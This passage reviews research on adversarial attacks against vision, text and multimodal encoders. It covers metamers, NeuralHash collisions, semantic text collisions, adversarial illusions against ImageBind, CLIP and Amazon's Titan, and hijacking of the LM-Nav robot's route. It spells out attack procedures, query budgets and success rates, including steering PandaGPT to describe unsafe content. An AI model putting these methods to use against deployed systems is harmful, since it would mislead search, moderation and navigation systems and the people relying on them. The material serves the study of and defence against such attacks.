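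Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network. If it had replaced them with new ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers any better. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, even in a lenient test with 16 choices.

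More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers far more often. That version blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones.

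These results can be reconciled with those of Tramèr and colleagues, who found that robust training made digit classifiers more invariant, because the two experiments examined different parts of an equivalence class. Tramèr and colleagues looked at small changes to a digit that change its meaning, whereas a metamer search starts from noise, far from any natural picture. Robust training could increase invariance to those small changes while reducing it far from natural pictures.

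The search also does not sample the equivalence class evenly, because gradient descent from noise tends to stop at members that still resemble noise. So although the experiments show that every network tested has class members people would find unrecognisable, they do not measure what share of the class those members make up.

People might also have peculiar invariances, but researchers can't check by running gradient descent through a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable in a system that recognises objects, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

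### Searching with human feedback

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) searched for images that people cannot tell apart but that a network responds to differently. Their program changes a photograph step by step, using people's answers to decide how large the next change should be.

The researchers derived the directions of change from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At an early, a middle and a late stage of the network, they measured how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture. They then used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find three main ways in which these measurements vary across 1,000 photographs. To move a picture in one of these directions, they adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the measurements had shifted by the desired amount.

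Eight participants each completed about 1,350 trials. In each trial, the participant saw the original and the altered picture one after the other, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. This procedure converges on the size of change that a person identifies correctly about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

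Participants needed larger image changes to notice altered early-stage features than altered late-stage ones, as measured by pixel contrast and several other image measures. The network's early stages thus respond to differences that people miss, a form of oversensitivity. Feather and colleagues measured a different fault, so the two studies do not contradict each other about which stages are more like human vision. The study maps only a small part of what people treat alike, because the pictures appeared to the side of where participants were looking and the search covered only nine directions, each followed both ways.

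### Following a path of constant confidence

Metamers are separate points, and in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the images that a network treats alike are connected. A level set contains all images to which a classifier assigns the same confidence for one class. The paper's algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source photograph, such as one of a goose, and moves towards a target photograph of a different class, such as a terrier, while keeping the classifier's confidence in "goose" high.

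Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient g of the loss for the class "goose". Moving along g lowers the confidence fastest.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g. To first order, moving in this direction does not change the confidence. Move 1% of the way.
3. Take a small step against g to restore any confidence lost because the level set is curved. This correction changes each pixel value by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.
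4. Stop if the confidence has dropped more than 0.2 below that of the source photograph. Otherwise repeat, for up to 400 rounds.

For example, if the gradient is (1, 0) and the target is offset from the current image by (4, 3), the second step keeps only (0, 3). In a real image space, the second step removes only one direction out of 150,528, so it usually preserves nearly all of the movement towards the target. The results confirm this, since moving 1% of the remaining distance 100 times leaves 37% of it, and the measured distance to the target shrank at almost exactly this rate. The correction in the third step is still necessary. Without it, the final images in one test were on average more than ten times as far from their targets.

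The researchers used about 1,000 source photographs from ImageNet, with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was 0.008 per pixel value, or about two steps on the 8-bit scale. The final images looked like the targets, but the network still gave them the source photographs' labels.

Such a final image is also an ordinary adversarial example, made from the terrier photograph. The new finding is that confidence stayed high for the images in between, both along the algorithm's own path, which can bend, and along the straight line from the source to the final image. With ordinary targeted attacks, however, confidence typically fell to nearly zero on the straight line between the attacked image and a real photograph of the class.

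The team also measured confidence across triangles, each with the source photograph at one corner and final images at the other two. The table gives the average confidence in the source photograph's class. DeiT-S is a vision transformer.

| Network | Source photographs | Straight lines | Triangles | Final image's difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
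| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The triangle averages include points on the two straight lines from the source. Each triangle had 66 evenly spaced test points, 21 of which lie on those lines if the points form a regular grid. The other 45 would then have an average confidence of about 0.37 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one. The standard network's region for "goose" therefore resembles a set of spikes pointing toward other pictures, with lower confidence between them. The adversarially trained network's region is much fuller because its confidence stays higher between the lines.

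Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. Part of the gap instead arises because the robust network's final images stayed further from their targets, which keeps the triangles closer to the source. But when the team stopped the search on the standard network after 200 rounds, leaving its images even further from the targets (0.052), the triangle average rose only to 0.70. The conclusion holds up for ResNet-50, but the two transformers do not show the same increase.

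Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the regions as star-like. A set is star-like if the straight lines from some central point to every member stay inside the set. The experiments support a weaker claim, that many straight lines from a photograph stay inside its region. The ordinary attacks found some members that are separated from the photograph by a gap of low confidence on the straight line between them, so the region is not star-like around every photograph. A curved path might still connect them, but the researchers did not look for one.

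The method also holds only one number constant, the confidence, which leaves 150,527 dimensions in which to move at almost every image. Two images can both receive 99% confidence for "goose" and still have very different embeddings, so a path of constant confidence can pass through many of the encoder's equivalence classes. Studies of CLIP-type models in 2024 worked with the embeddings directly.

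### NeuralHash and the extra step from embedding to hash

Systems that look for copies of known pictures often reduce each picture to a hash, a short string of bits. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same after resizing or compression and to differ between unrelated pictures.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos bound for its iCloud storage service against hashes of known child sexual abuse images. The hash function, NeuralHash, first uses a neural network to turn a photo into an embedding of 128 numbers. It then multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers and keeps only whether each is positive or negative, which gives a 96-bit hash.

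Both operations after the network are many-to-one. A matrix that turns 128 numbers into 96 has a null space of at least 32 dimensions, so some changes to the embedding have no effect on the hash. Keeping only the signs then discards the size of each of the 96 numbers. Two images can therefore have the same hash even if their embeddings are far apart.

For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 1) and (0.1, 5) have a cosine similarity of only 0.34 but get the same hash, because all their numbers are positive. The embeddings (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) have a cosine similarity above 0.999 but get different hashes. Taking signs can therefore add both excessive invariance and oversensitivity. It also makes attacks easier, because the attacker only has to move 96 numbers to the correct side of zero rather than match the embedding.

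Apple's operating systems already contained the network. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it and published a working version, and according to OSnews, a user called Cory Cornelius then produced a collision. 9to5Mac reported that this took only hours. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) records Apple's reply that the extracted function was not the final version. In early tests described in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

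Other collisions occurred without an attacker. For *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow computed hashes for all 1.43 million images in a version of ImageNet. Excluding identical files, he found 595 collisions, nearly all between versions of the same picture. Two were between unrelated pictures, one pairing a nail with a ski and the other a hatchet with a nematode worm.

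Dwyer put the collision rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice, so the rate is 2 in about 1 trillion. That is still tiny, and Dwyer judged that NeuralHash worked better than expected. However, unrelated photographs share hashes far more often than the length of the hash suggests. If the hashes were spread evenly over all 2^96 possibilities, the expected number of collisions among so many pairs would be about 10^−17.

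The collision rate also depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between visibly different pictures. The first appeared after about 70,000 photographs, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2^48 (280 trillion). The same number of pictures without people produced no such collisions. Per pair of images, collisions between faces were about 300 times as common as those Dwyer found in ImageNet.

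For faces, many of the 96 bits strongly favored 1 or 0, and many pairs of bits tended to have the same value or opposite values. Faces therefore use only a small part of the available hashes. In a test that counted only identical hashes as matches, the function also missed about two thirds of the pictures that it should have matched with a duplicate or near-copy. Apple's documents indicate that its system would also accept slightly different hashes, which would catch more copies but produce more false matches. Apple reproduced the results. It had withdrawn its scanning plan after the criticism in 2021, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all its devices.

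The sets of images that share a NeuralHash may have a fairly simple shape. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, presented at a 2022 workshop, found that NeuralHash is approximately linear and used this to produce near-collisions without access to the network. If the function were exactly linear before its last step, which keeps only the signs of the outputs, any blend of two images with the same hash would also have that hash, because an average of two numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. Each set would then have no gaps, unlike the regions that Balasubramanian and colleagues found.

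Artificial NeuralHash collisions do not necessarily deceive other encoders. Roboflow gave one colliding pair to CLIP, which matched the real photograph with words related to dogs and the artificial image with words such as "generated". Apple had said that a second, independent network on its servers would check every match before a person reviewed it. This check would stop an image made only for NeuralHash, but an attacker who also obtained the second network could search for an image that deceives both. Dwyer considered it unclear how hard that would be.

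### Unrelated texts that models judge similar

An attacker cannot apply gradient descent directly to text, because a word can only be replaced by another word, whereas a pixel value can change slightly. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) worked around this in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* and produced "semantic collisions", unrelated texts that a model scores as similar in meaning.

Their method first lets each position in the text hold a mixture of words, such as 60% "bank" and 40% "river", and gives the model the weighted average of their word vectors. Because the weights can change gradually, the attacker can use gradients to raise the similarity to a chosen text. A left-to-right search then replaces each mixture with one of its highest-weighted words and keeps the combinations with the highest similarity. The two stages repeat until the similarity stops rising. To keep the result unrelated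 to the chosen text, the method excludes that text's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scores as most similar to it.

This produces nonsensical text. A second version builds fluent text by taking likely next words from a language model and favouring those that raise the similarity. The researchers tested both versions on models derived from BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

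| Test | Nonsense text | Fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts the text as a paraphrase (news sentences) | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Model accepts the text as a paraphrase (Quora questions) | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Inserted text moves an irrelevant article into the top 10 search results | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Model ranks the text first among suggested replies in a chat | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Model ranks the text first as a summary of an article | 99.4% | 30.4% |

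The irrelevant articles had started at ranks between 900 and 1,000. In every test, the nonsense texts had higher average similarity scores than the correct answers, such as real paraphrases.

The texts are not always completely unrelated. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer or its sellers are running a hoax, one nonsense text contained "marijuana" and "Seller". The researchers used another automatic similarity score to check whether the texts were unrelated. It was negative on average for the collisions and positive for the correct answers, but they report no human ratings.

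A high similarity score also does not always mean that two embeddings nearly coincide. The paraphrase and search models take both texts together as input, so they do not compute a separate embedding for each. One of the chat models computes separate embeddings but compares them by their dot product without scaling them to length 1, so a long vector can score highly even if it points in a somewhat different direction. These results show excessive invariance in the models' similarity scores, but they are weaker evidence of it in the embeddings.

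On both paraphrase datasets, a filter for improbable text caught 90% of the nonsense texts without removing any real sentences. To catch 90% of the fluent texts, it would have had to remove 95% of the real news sentences and 21% of the real Quora questions.

Like late-stage metamers, the collisions were tied to particular models. Song and colleagues took nonsense paraphrases made for one BERT model and tested them on another that differed only in its random training seed. 64.5% still worked, but none worked on a model derived from RoBERTa.

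## 2023 to 2024: Matching any image to any text or sound

The attacks described so far match an image to another image, or a text to another text. In a shared embedding space, an attacker can also match an image to a text or a sound. For example, to make a photograph of a street count as "a criminal with a gun", the attacker can use the text encoder to turn those words into a target vector, without needing a picture of a criminal.

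One altered input can also mislead many systems. A search engine, a classifier and an image generator may all use the same public encoder and work only from its output. If the embedding of an altered photograph is close to that of an unrelated sentence, all three receive a misleading vector, and so will any system later built on that encoder.

### Adversarial illusions

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used the name "adversarial illusion" for an altered image or sound that a person takes for the original, but whose embedding is close to that of a target the attacker chose, which is a different kind of input. The application under attack does not have to accept the target's kind of input. For example, an attacker can use a sentence as the target when attacking a program that only turns photographs into spoken descriptions.

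The method matches embeddings within a perturbation budget, but it maximises cosine similarity to the target's embedding instead of minimising a distance. Each search took up to 7,500 steps. The same procedure also works for altering sounds, and the target could be a sound too, but all the targets in the measured results were texts.

With access to the weights, the team attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP with an added sound encoder. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and gave each a random target label. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its own label was 0.29. Changing each pixel value by at most one step on the 8-bit scale gave an average similarity of 0.57 with the target label, and ImageBind assigned that label to 93% of the pictures. With changes of up to 16 steps, the average similarity was 0.96 and ImageBind assigned the target label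 to every picture.

Sounds were about as easy to attack. With a large enough budget, ImageBind gave all 100 altered clips their target labels, although it was not trained on pairs of sounds and texts. Attacks on thermal images also had a 100% success rate, but that test had only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind mislabelled 32% of the thermal images before any attack.

The image generator BindDiffusion then produced pictures from the attacked encoder's embeddings of the altered photographs. A separate classifier, which worked from pixels, gave 64% of these pictures the target label. It never gave that label to the altered photographs themselves, and it gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the attack.

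For text, the researchers matched thermal images to "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a language model that receives ImageBind embeddings, what the images showed. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the answers described something unsafe, according to the paper's table, or 64% according to its prose. GPT-4o found nothing unsafe in the answers about the original images.

### Attacks without the encoder's weights

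The table gives the success rates for classifying altered photographs at a budget of 16/255. OpenCLIP is a family of openly available CLIP models, and Titan is an encoder that Amazon offers only as a paid online service. The last two columns compare the cosine between altered photographs and their targets with the usual cosine between photographs and their own labels.

| What the attacker uses | Encoder attacked | Success | Cosine with target | Usual cosine |
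|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder's weights | ImageBind | 100% | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| The encoder's weights | AudioCLIP | 100% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Weights of two OpenCLIP models | ImageBind | 100% | not given | 0.29 |
| Weights of two OpenCLIP models | AudioCLIP, partly trained | 90% | not given | 0.14 |
| 18,942 queries on average | ImageBind | 98% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 4,112 queries on average | AudioCLIP | 100% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
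| 20,919 queries on average | Titan | 30% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| OpenCLIP weights and 18,019 queries | Titan | 42% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In their presentation slides, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.5% for transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on surrogate models. That average covers four encoders, including the two OpenCLIP models used as surrogates. The average for the other two, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, is 95%.

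ImageBind and AudioCLIP are also closely related to the surrogates. ImageBind's image encoder started from a CLIP vision transformer, and AudioCLIP started from a CLIP ResNet. The 90% result for AudioCLIP applies to a partly trained version that was probably still close to CLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the finished version. With only one surrogate, illusions almost never transferred between vision transformers and ResNets (0% to 1%).

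A query attack needs only the encoder's output embeddings, not its weights. The attacker sends an image to the encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the returned embedding and the target's. A random search then changes parts of the image and keeps the changes that increase the similarity. The slides give a success rate of 98% for both open encoders, while the paper's table gives 100% for AudioCLIP.

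These searches stopped as soon as the classifier chose the target label, which left the cosine similarities near those of genuine pairs. Those similarities were too low for image generation, and none of the generated pictures received the target label. Using the full 100,000 queries on each photograph raised the cosine similarity in ImageBind to 0.37 and the generator's success rate to 38%.

Only 3% of the illusions made with open models worked directly against Amazon's Titan, but using them as starting points raised the query attack's success rate from 30% to 42%. Both success rates are rough because the tests used only 50 pictures. The queries cost a little over a dollar per picture at the time.

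### Why an altered image can be closer to a text than a real photograph is

Contrastive training rewards a true pair for being closer than the mismatched pairs, which does not require a high cosine. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of 1,000 other captions. After CLIP multiplies these by 100, the true caption gets a probability of 99.97%. The loss is then almost zero, so training does little to raise the 0.30. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that both the loss and its gradient approach zero once every true pair is closer than all the mismatched ones. An attacker maximises the cosine itself, for one picture and one text, and continues long after it exceeds the cosine of every genuine pair.

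*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions, which also contributes to the low cosines of genuine pairs. The distance between the centres of the two regions, called the modality gap, was 0.82 in a space where every embedding has length 1.

The gap accounts for about half of the average squared distance between a photograph and its caption. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.4. The average over true pairs equals the square of the gap, which is 0.67, plus the variation of individual pairs around the gap. That variation comes from differences between a particular photograph and its caption, such as details that the caption leaves out.

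Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. Before training, a deep network's embeddings already all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, even when both process the same data. Training does not bring the cones together. When the team trained CLIP models from scratch on a smaller dataset, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings to nearly close the gap, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training.

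The starting cones are therefore not the whole cause, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training. Chowers and colleagues connect the two explanations by proving that if the embeddings start in two tight, distant clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the line between the clusters' centres. Under a further condition, training then matches each text to its image only in the other directions, so every text ends up offset from its image by the same vector.

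### What the gap means for attacks

The encoder places ordinary photographs in the image region, but its output isn't confined to that region. With CLIP's gap of 0.82, a picture that differed from a text only by the gap would have a cosine of 0.66 with it. An altered picture has to leave the image region to reach a much higher cosine. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) observed that pictures in CLIP moved towards the text region as an attack raised their cosine with a target text.

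This makes the pictures conspicuous, and simple outlier detectors can find them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, derive what an attacker gives up by hiding. Suppose that the altered picture's embedding must stay within a distance r of the centre of the image region, and that the centre of the target texts is a distance d away, with d larger than r. The best position is on the line between the centres, which leaves a distance of d − r. The average squared distance to the target texts is then at least

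(d − r)² + the spread of the texts around their centre

The formula assumes the attacker can place the embedding anywhere, so the limits of the encoder and the pixel budget can only weaken the attack. The same paper found that illusions are often tied to one phrase. An image made to match "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that phrase but much lower in a search for "A walking elephant".

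Altered images with a higher cosine similarity to the target text also do not always mislead later models more. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to turn the text "A huge tiger" into a picture, then altered ImageNet photographs to match that picture in ImageBind. At a budget of 16/255, BindDiffusion generated new pictures from the altered photographs, and a classifier recognised a tiger in 98% of them. When the photographs were matched directly to the text, the figure was 51%, even though their average cosine with the text was 0.93. The experiment used a single target phrase, and the classifier chose among ten animals.

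Sawai and Zhou tested random target classes and measured whether captioning models described the target. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, using a generated picture as an intermediate step did no better than matching the text directly (54% against 55%). Their own method matches the text directly but adds a term that keeps the embedding on the image side of the gap. On ImageNet pictures, the term raised the captioning success rate from 44.0% to 57.4%, while classification success was 100% with or without it. Strengthening the term lowered the captioning success rate again.

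A captioning model trained only on text embeddings also did what the attacker wanted more often when the altered pictures stayed on the image side (72.0%, against 57.4% on the text side). The difference therefore cannot be due only to captioning models learning from image embeddings and handling text-like ones badly. The attacks of Dou and colleagues and of Sawai and Zhou in these comparisons all used the encoder's weights.

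Chowers and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a smaller gap between image and text embeddings makes a model less likely to change its answer when its embeddings shift slightly. If every text is a distance G from the images along one direction, moving one text by a small amount e in that direction changes its squared distance to every image by about 2Ge, so the same shift matters more when G is large. Moving one group of embeddings towards the other after training reduced this effect without lowering accuracy. This helps against rounding errors and reworded captions, but it may not protect against embedding matching, which can move an image embedding much further.

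### Matching photographs to toxic phrases

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues tested how widely this kind of matching works. They used photographs from ImageNet and MS-COCO, toxic comments of one, two and three tokens (68, 332 and 592 comments), and longer toxic comments from a public collection. Their embedding matching has no fixed perturbation budget and relies on small steps to keep the changes small. A run took about 8,000 to 40,000 steps, depending on the step size, and every step used the encoder's weights.

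Every attempt with the short comments succeeded. In one example, the researchers matched a single photograph of a strawberry to each of the 68 one-token comments in turn, and ImageBind assigned the intended comment a probability close to 1 every time. In another, they matched photographs of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel to the text "speed limit 70".

ImageBind, the model used to alter the pictures, also classified them to test whether the attack had worked. A picture passed if the intended text scored higher than the other texts on the list, which is easier than reaching a particular cosine similarity. The 100% rate is good evidence that an attacker with the weights can steer this encoder almost at will. It does not measure how other encoders respond to the pictures, or whether a captioning model would repeat the phrase. Salman and colleagues argue that every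 later component inherits the problem because it receives the same embedding, but the results for generated pictures and captions show that components differ in how close a match they need.

The paper's two measures of distortion do not agree. Its average straight-line distance between original and altered ImageNet pictures is 0.98 for one-token comments, 0.83 for two and 0.47 for three. It also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, of 43 decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the two are linked by

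quality in decibels = 10 log₁₀(number of values / squared distance)

For 150,528 values and a distance of 0.98, this gives about 52 decibels. A quality of 43 decibels implies a distance of about 2.75, nearly three times as large. The paper reports that 4,500 pixels changed by more than 0.03, 795 of them by more than 0.05. These counts alone imply a distance of at least 2.4, which supports the larger distance.

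Even a distance of 2.75 is small for a whole picture, because it changes a typical pixel value by less than two steps on the 8-bit scale. But for one-token comments, the largest change to any value in a picture averaged 0.09, or about 23 steps. Many of these pictures would therefore exceed the 16/255 limit used in the illusion experiments, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Redirecting a robot

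*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to LM-Nav, a robot navigation system that follows written instructions. LM-Nav stores a map of places, each with a front and a rear photograph. A language model extracts landmarks such as "a stop sign" or "a white truck" from the instruction, and CLIP scores how well each place's photographs match each landmark. A route planner then looks for a short path with high scores.

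The attacker picks a destination and computes the shortest path to it. A program then selects the places along this path that already most resemble the landmarks, in the right order, and alters their photographs to match the landmark texts. If other places still score higher for a landmark, the program alters their photographs to match the picture on the map that fits that landmark least. The planner then receives scores that make the attacker's path appear to pass all the landmarks.

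The researchers tested this on two recorded outdoor maps, of 278 and 241 places, with ten routes on each. All 20 routes ended somewhere other than intended. On the larger map, 90% of routes reached the attacker's chosen destination, compared with 30% on the smaller one. Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to the way LM-Nav adds up scores over successive landmarks. A high total at an earlier place could outweigh the destination's score and bring the route back to that place.

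The settings are also consistent with the gap between images and texts. The procedure was set to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 when the target was another photograph, but only 0.75 when it was a text. Matching a text still distorted the pictures slightly more, with an average quality of 40 decibels, compared with 43 for matching a photograph.

This attack requires CLIP's weights, which are public, and permission to change the photographs stored in the map. The attacker must also know the landmarks in the instruction. Islam and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the map could achieve a similar effect by placing physical objects or patterns along the route, but they did not test this.

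## 2024: The local geometry of a vision transformer's embeddings

Embedding matching succeeds on almost any photograph, usually with changes too small to see. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures*, Salman and colleagues tried to explain this by studying how ImageBind's image encoder responds to small changes to a picture. They concluded that the space of images contains large flat regions in which very different pictures share an embedding, and that every picture also has directions in which the embedding changes quickly.

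### Splitting a change into patterns

Let f(x) be the embedding of an image x, and let Δx be a small change to its pixel values. Then

f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + J Δx

where J is the encoder's Jacobian at x, with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. A singular value decomposition writes J as a sum of 1,024 simple parts:

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₁₀₂₄u₁₀₂₄v₁₀₂₄ᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern of pixel changes, each uᵢ is a direction in the embedding space, and sᵢ is the singular value that links them. The patterns vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the directions uᵢ. Adding the pattern vᵢ at a strength of 0.01 moves the embedding by 0.01 × sᵢ in the direction uᵢ.

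Any change to the image combines these patterns with a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder lies in the null space, so to first order it has no effect on the embedding. Salman and colleagues call the space of the remaining patterns the normal space.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

Suppose an attacker wants to move the embedding by d, the difference between the target embedding and the current one. In the linear approximation, the attacker has to solve J Δx = d. If Δx contains the pattern vᵢ at strength aᵢ, the embedding moves by sᵢaᵢ along uᵢ, which must equal uᵢ·d, the part of d in that direction. So aᵢ = (uᵢ·d) / sᵢ. A null-space part would make the change longer without helping, so the shortest solution has none. If all the singular values are positive, its length is given by

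‖Δx‖² = (u₁·d)² / s₁² + (u₂·d)² / s₂² + … + (u₁₀₂₄·d)² / s₁₀₂₄²

For example, let d have length 1 and point along a direction whose singular value is 10. Two embeddings of length 1 that are this far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The required change to the pixels has length 1/10 = 0.1. If it is spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, each changes by 0.1 / √150,528, or about 0.00026 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifteenth of a step on the 8-bit scale.

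Moving the embedding along a direction with a small singular value takes a much larger input change. With a singular value of 0.1, the same shift would need a change of length 10. If d has a component of 0.8 along the strong direction and 0.6 along the weak one, the change has length √(0.08² + 6²), or about 6, nearly all of it needed for the weak direction. An attacker who moves only along the strong direction needs a change of length 0.08 and ends up 0.6 from the target. A few large singular values therefore let a small input change move an embedding far, but they do not put every target within reach of a small change.

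Gradient descent reduces the error fastest along directions with large singular values. At the start, the gradient of half the squared distance to the target is −Jᵀd, which combines only the patterns vᵢ and has no component in the null space. In the linear approximation, each step multiplies the remaining error along uᵢ by 1 − r sᵢ², where the learning rate r sets the step size. At a rate of 0.001, the error falls to 1% of its initial value in 44 steps along a direction with a singular value of 10, and in about 4,600 steps along one with a singular value of 1.

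Salman and colleagues report that their searches converged after about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 at 0.09. They attribute this tolerance for different rates to the encoder being nearly linear around each image. But on a linear map, plain gradient descent with a rate 90 times as high would need about a ninetieth of the steps, if it converged at all. Their searches needed about an eighth, so near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation.

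### Measurements on ImageBind

To measure sensitivity, the paper uses a local directional Lipschitz constant. For an image x and a direction v of length 1, this is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + βv) − f(x + αv)‖ ≤ L |β − α|

for all α and β up to a chosen size. It is the fastest rate at which the embedding changes along a short line through the image. For a linear map, the constant along vᵢ is exactly sᵢ.

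For the photograph the researchers analysed, a few singular values were much larger than the rest, and the constants measured along the patterns vᵢ agreed with the singular values. The constants were consistently small along 10,000 random directions within the null space. Along the directions that embedding matching followed, they were about 10,000 times as large as in the null space and about 100 times as large as in ordinary random directions.

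Part of this gap follows from the number of dimensions. A random direction spreads its length over all 150,528 dimensions, of which at most 1,024 affect the embedding to first order. If all the singular values were equal, a direction in the normal space would be about 12 times as sensitive as a typical random one (√(150,528 / 1,024)). If only one singular value were above zero, the corresponding direction would be 388 times as sensitive as a typical random one. A factor of 100 is well above 12, so the encoder's sensitivity is concentrated in far fewer than 1,024 directions.

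In another test, the researchers blended a photograph step by step into its altered version. The blend's embedding became less similar to the photograph's embedding, with cosine similarity falling roughly linearly, and more similar to the altered version's. The matching procedure also worked when it started from random noise. It worked on three sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and on five other families of vision transformer (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN), some of which learned from images without any text. The researchers showed example pictures for these other models but reported no success rates.

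In *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, the same group (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger test on ImageBind, using all 13,394 pictures in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They altered each picture to match the embedding of a typical member of each of the other nine classes, and all 120,546 attempts succeeded. ImageBind classified 99.38% of the original pictures correctly and none of the altered ones. The pictures were altered to cause errors, so this result does not predict the error rate in ordinary use, but it does show that the vulnerability is not limited to unusual photographs.

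### How far the linear approximation holds

A Jacobian describes an encoder only in the neighbourhood of one image. Salman and colleagues thought this neighbourhood could be large for transformers. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured its size in seven trained encoders, including CLIP but not ImageBind.

They changed 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and compared the embedding's actual movement with the predicted movement, J Δx. They counted the approximation as failing when the squared length of the movement was off by more than about 10%, or when the cosine between the actual and predicted movements fell below 0.9. For each photograph, they averaged the first measure over 2,048 random directions and the second over 256 of them. For the typical photograph, the approximation failed when pixel values had changed by an average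 of 0.05 steps on the 8-bit scale for CLIP and 0.31 steps for DINOv2, the encoder for which it held over the largest changes. Along v₁, the pattern with the largest singular value, the approximation for CLIP typically failed at or below the smallest change tested, 0.0066 steps.

The change in the worked example was 0.066 steps, ten times that size. Along CLIP's v₁, the squared movement typically fell to half the predicted value at only 0.017 steps. If the example's strong direction behaved like this, a change of length 0.1 would fall well short of the target. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would also erase the change, because 0.066 steps rounds to zero.

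Larger changes depart from the prediction in different ways, depending on their direction:

- Along v₁, a change of about one step moved CLIP's embedding only about 2.4% as far as predicted.
- In random directions, the embedding moved further than predicted at first, by a factor of up to 2.8 for CLIP. For changes of more than 4 to 20 steps, depending on the encoder, it moved less far than predicted.
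- In null-space directions, the predicted movement is zero. But at about one step, the embeddings of most photographs moved as far as the Jacobian predicts for an ordinary random direction.

The two groups' results agree for very small changes. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the Jacobian predicts that a change along v₁ moves the embedding 130 to 220 times as far as an equally large change in a random direction. By the reasoning above, an encoder that responded equally to three to nine directions and not at all to the rest would give the same ratio. The groups disagree about how far from the photograph this geometry extends.

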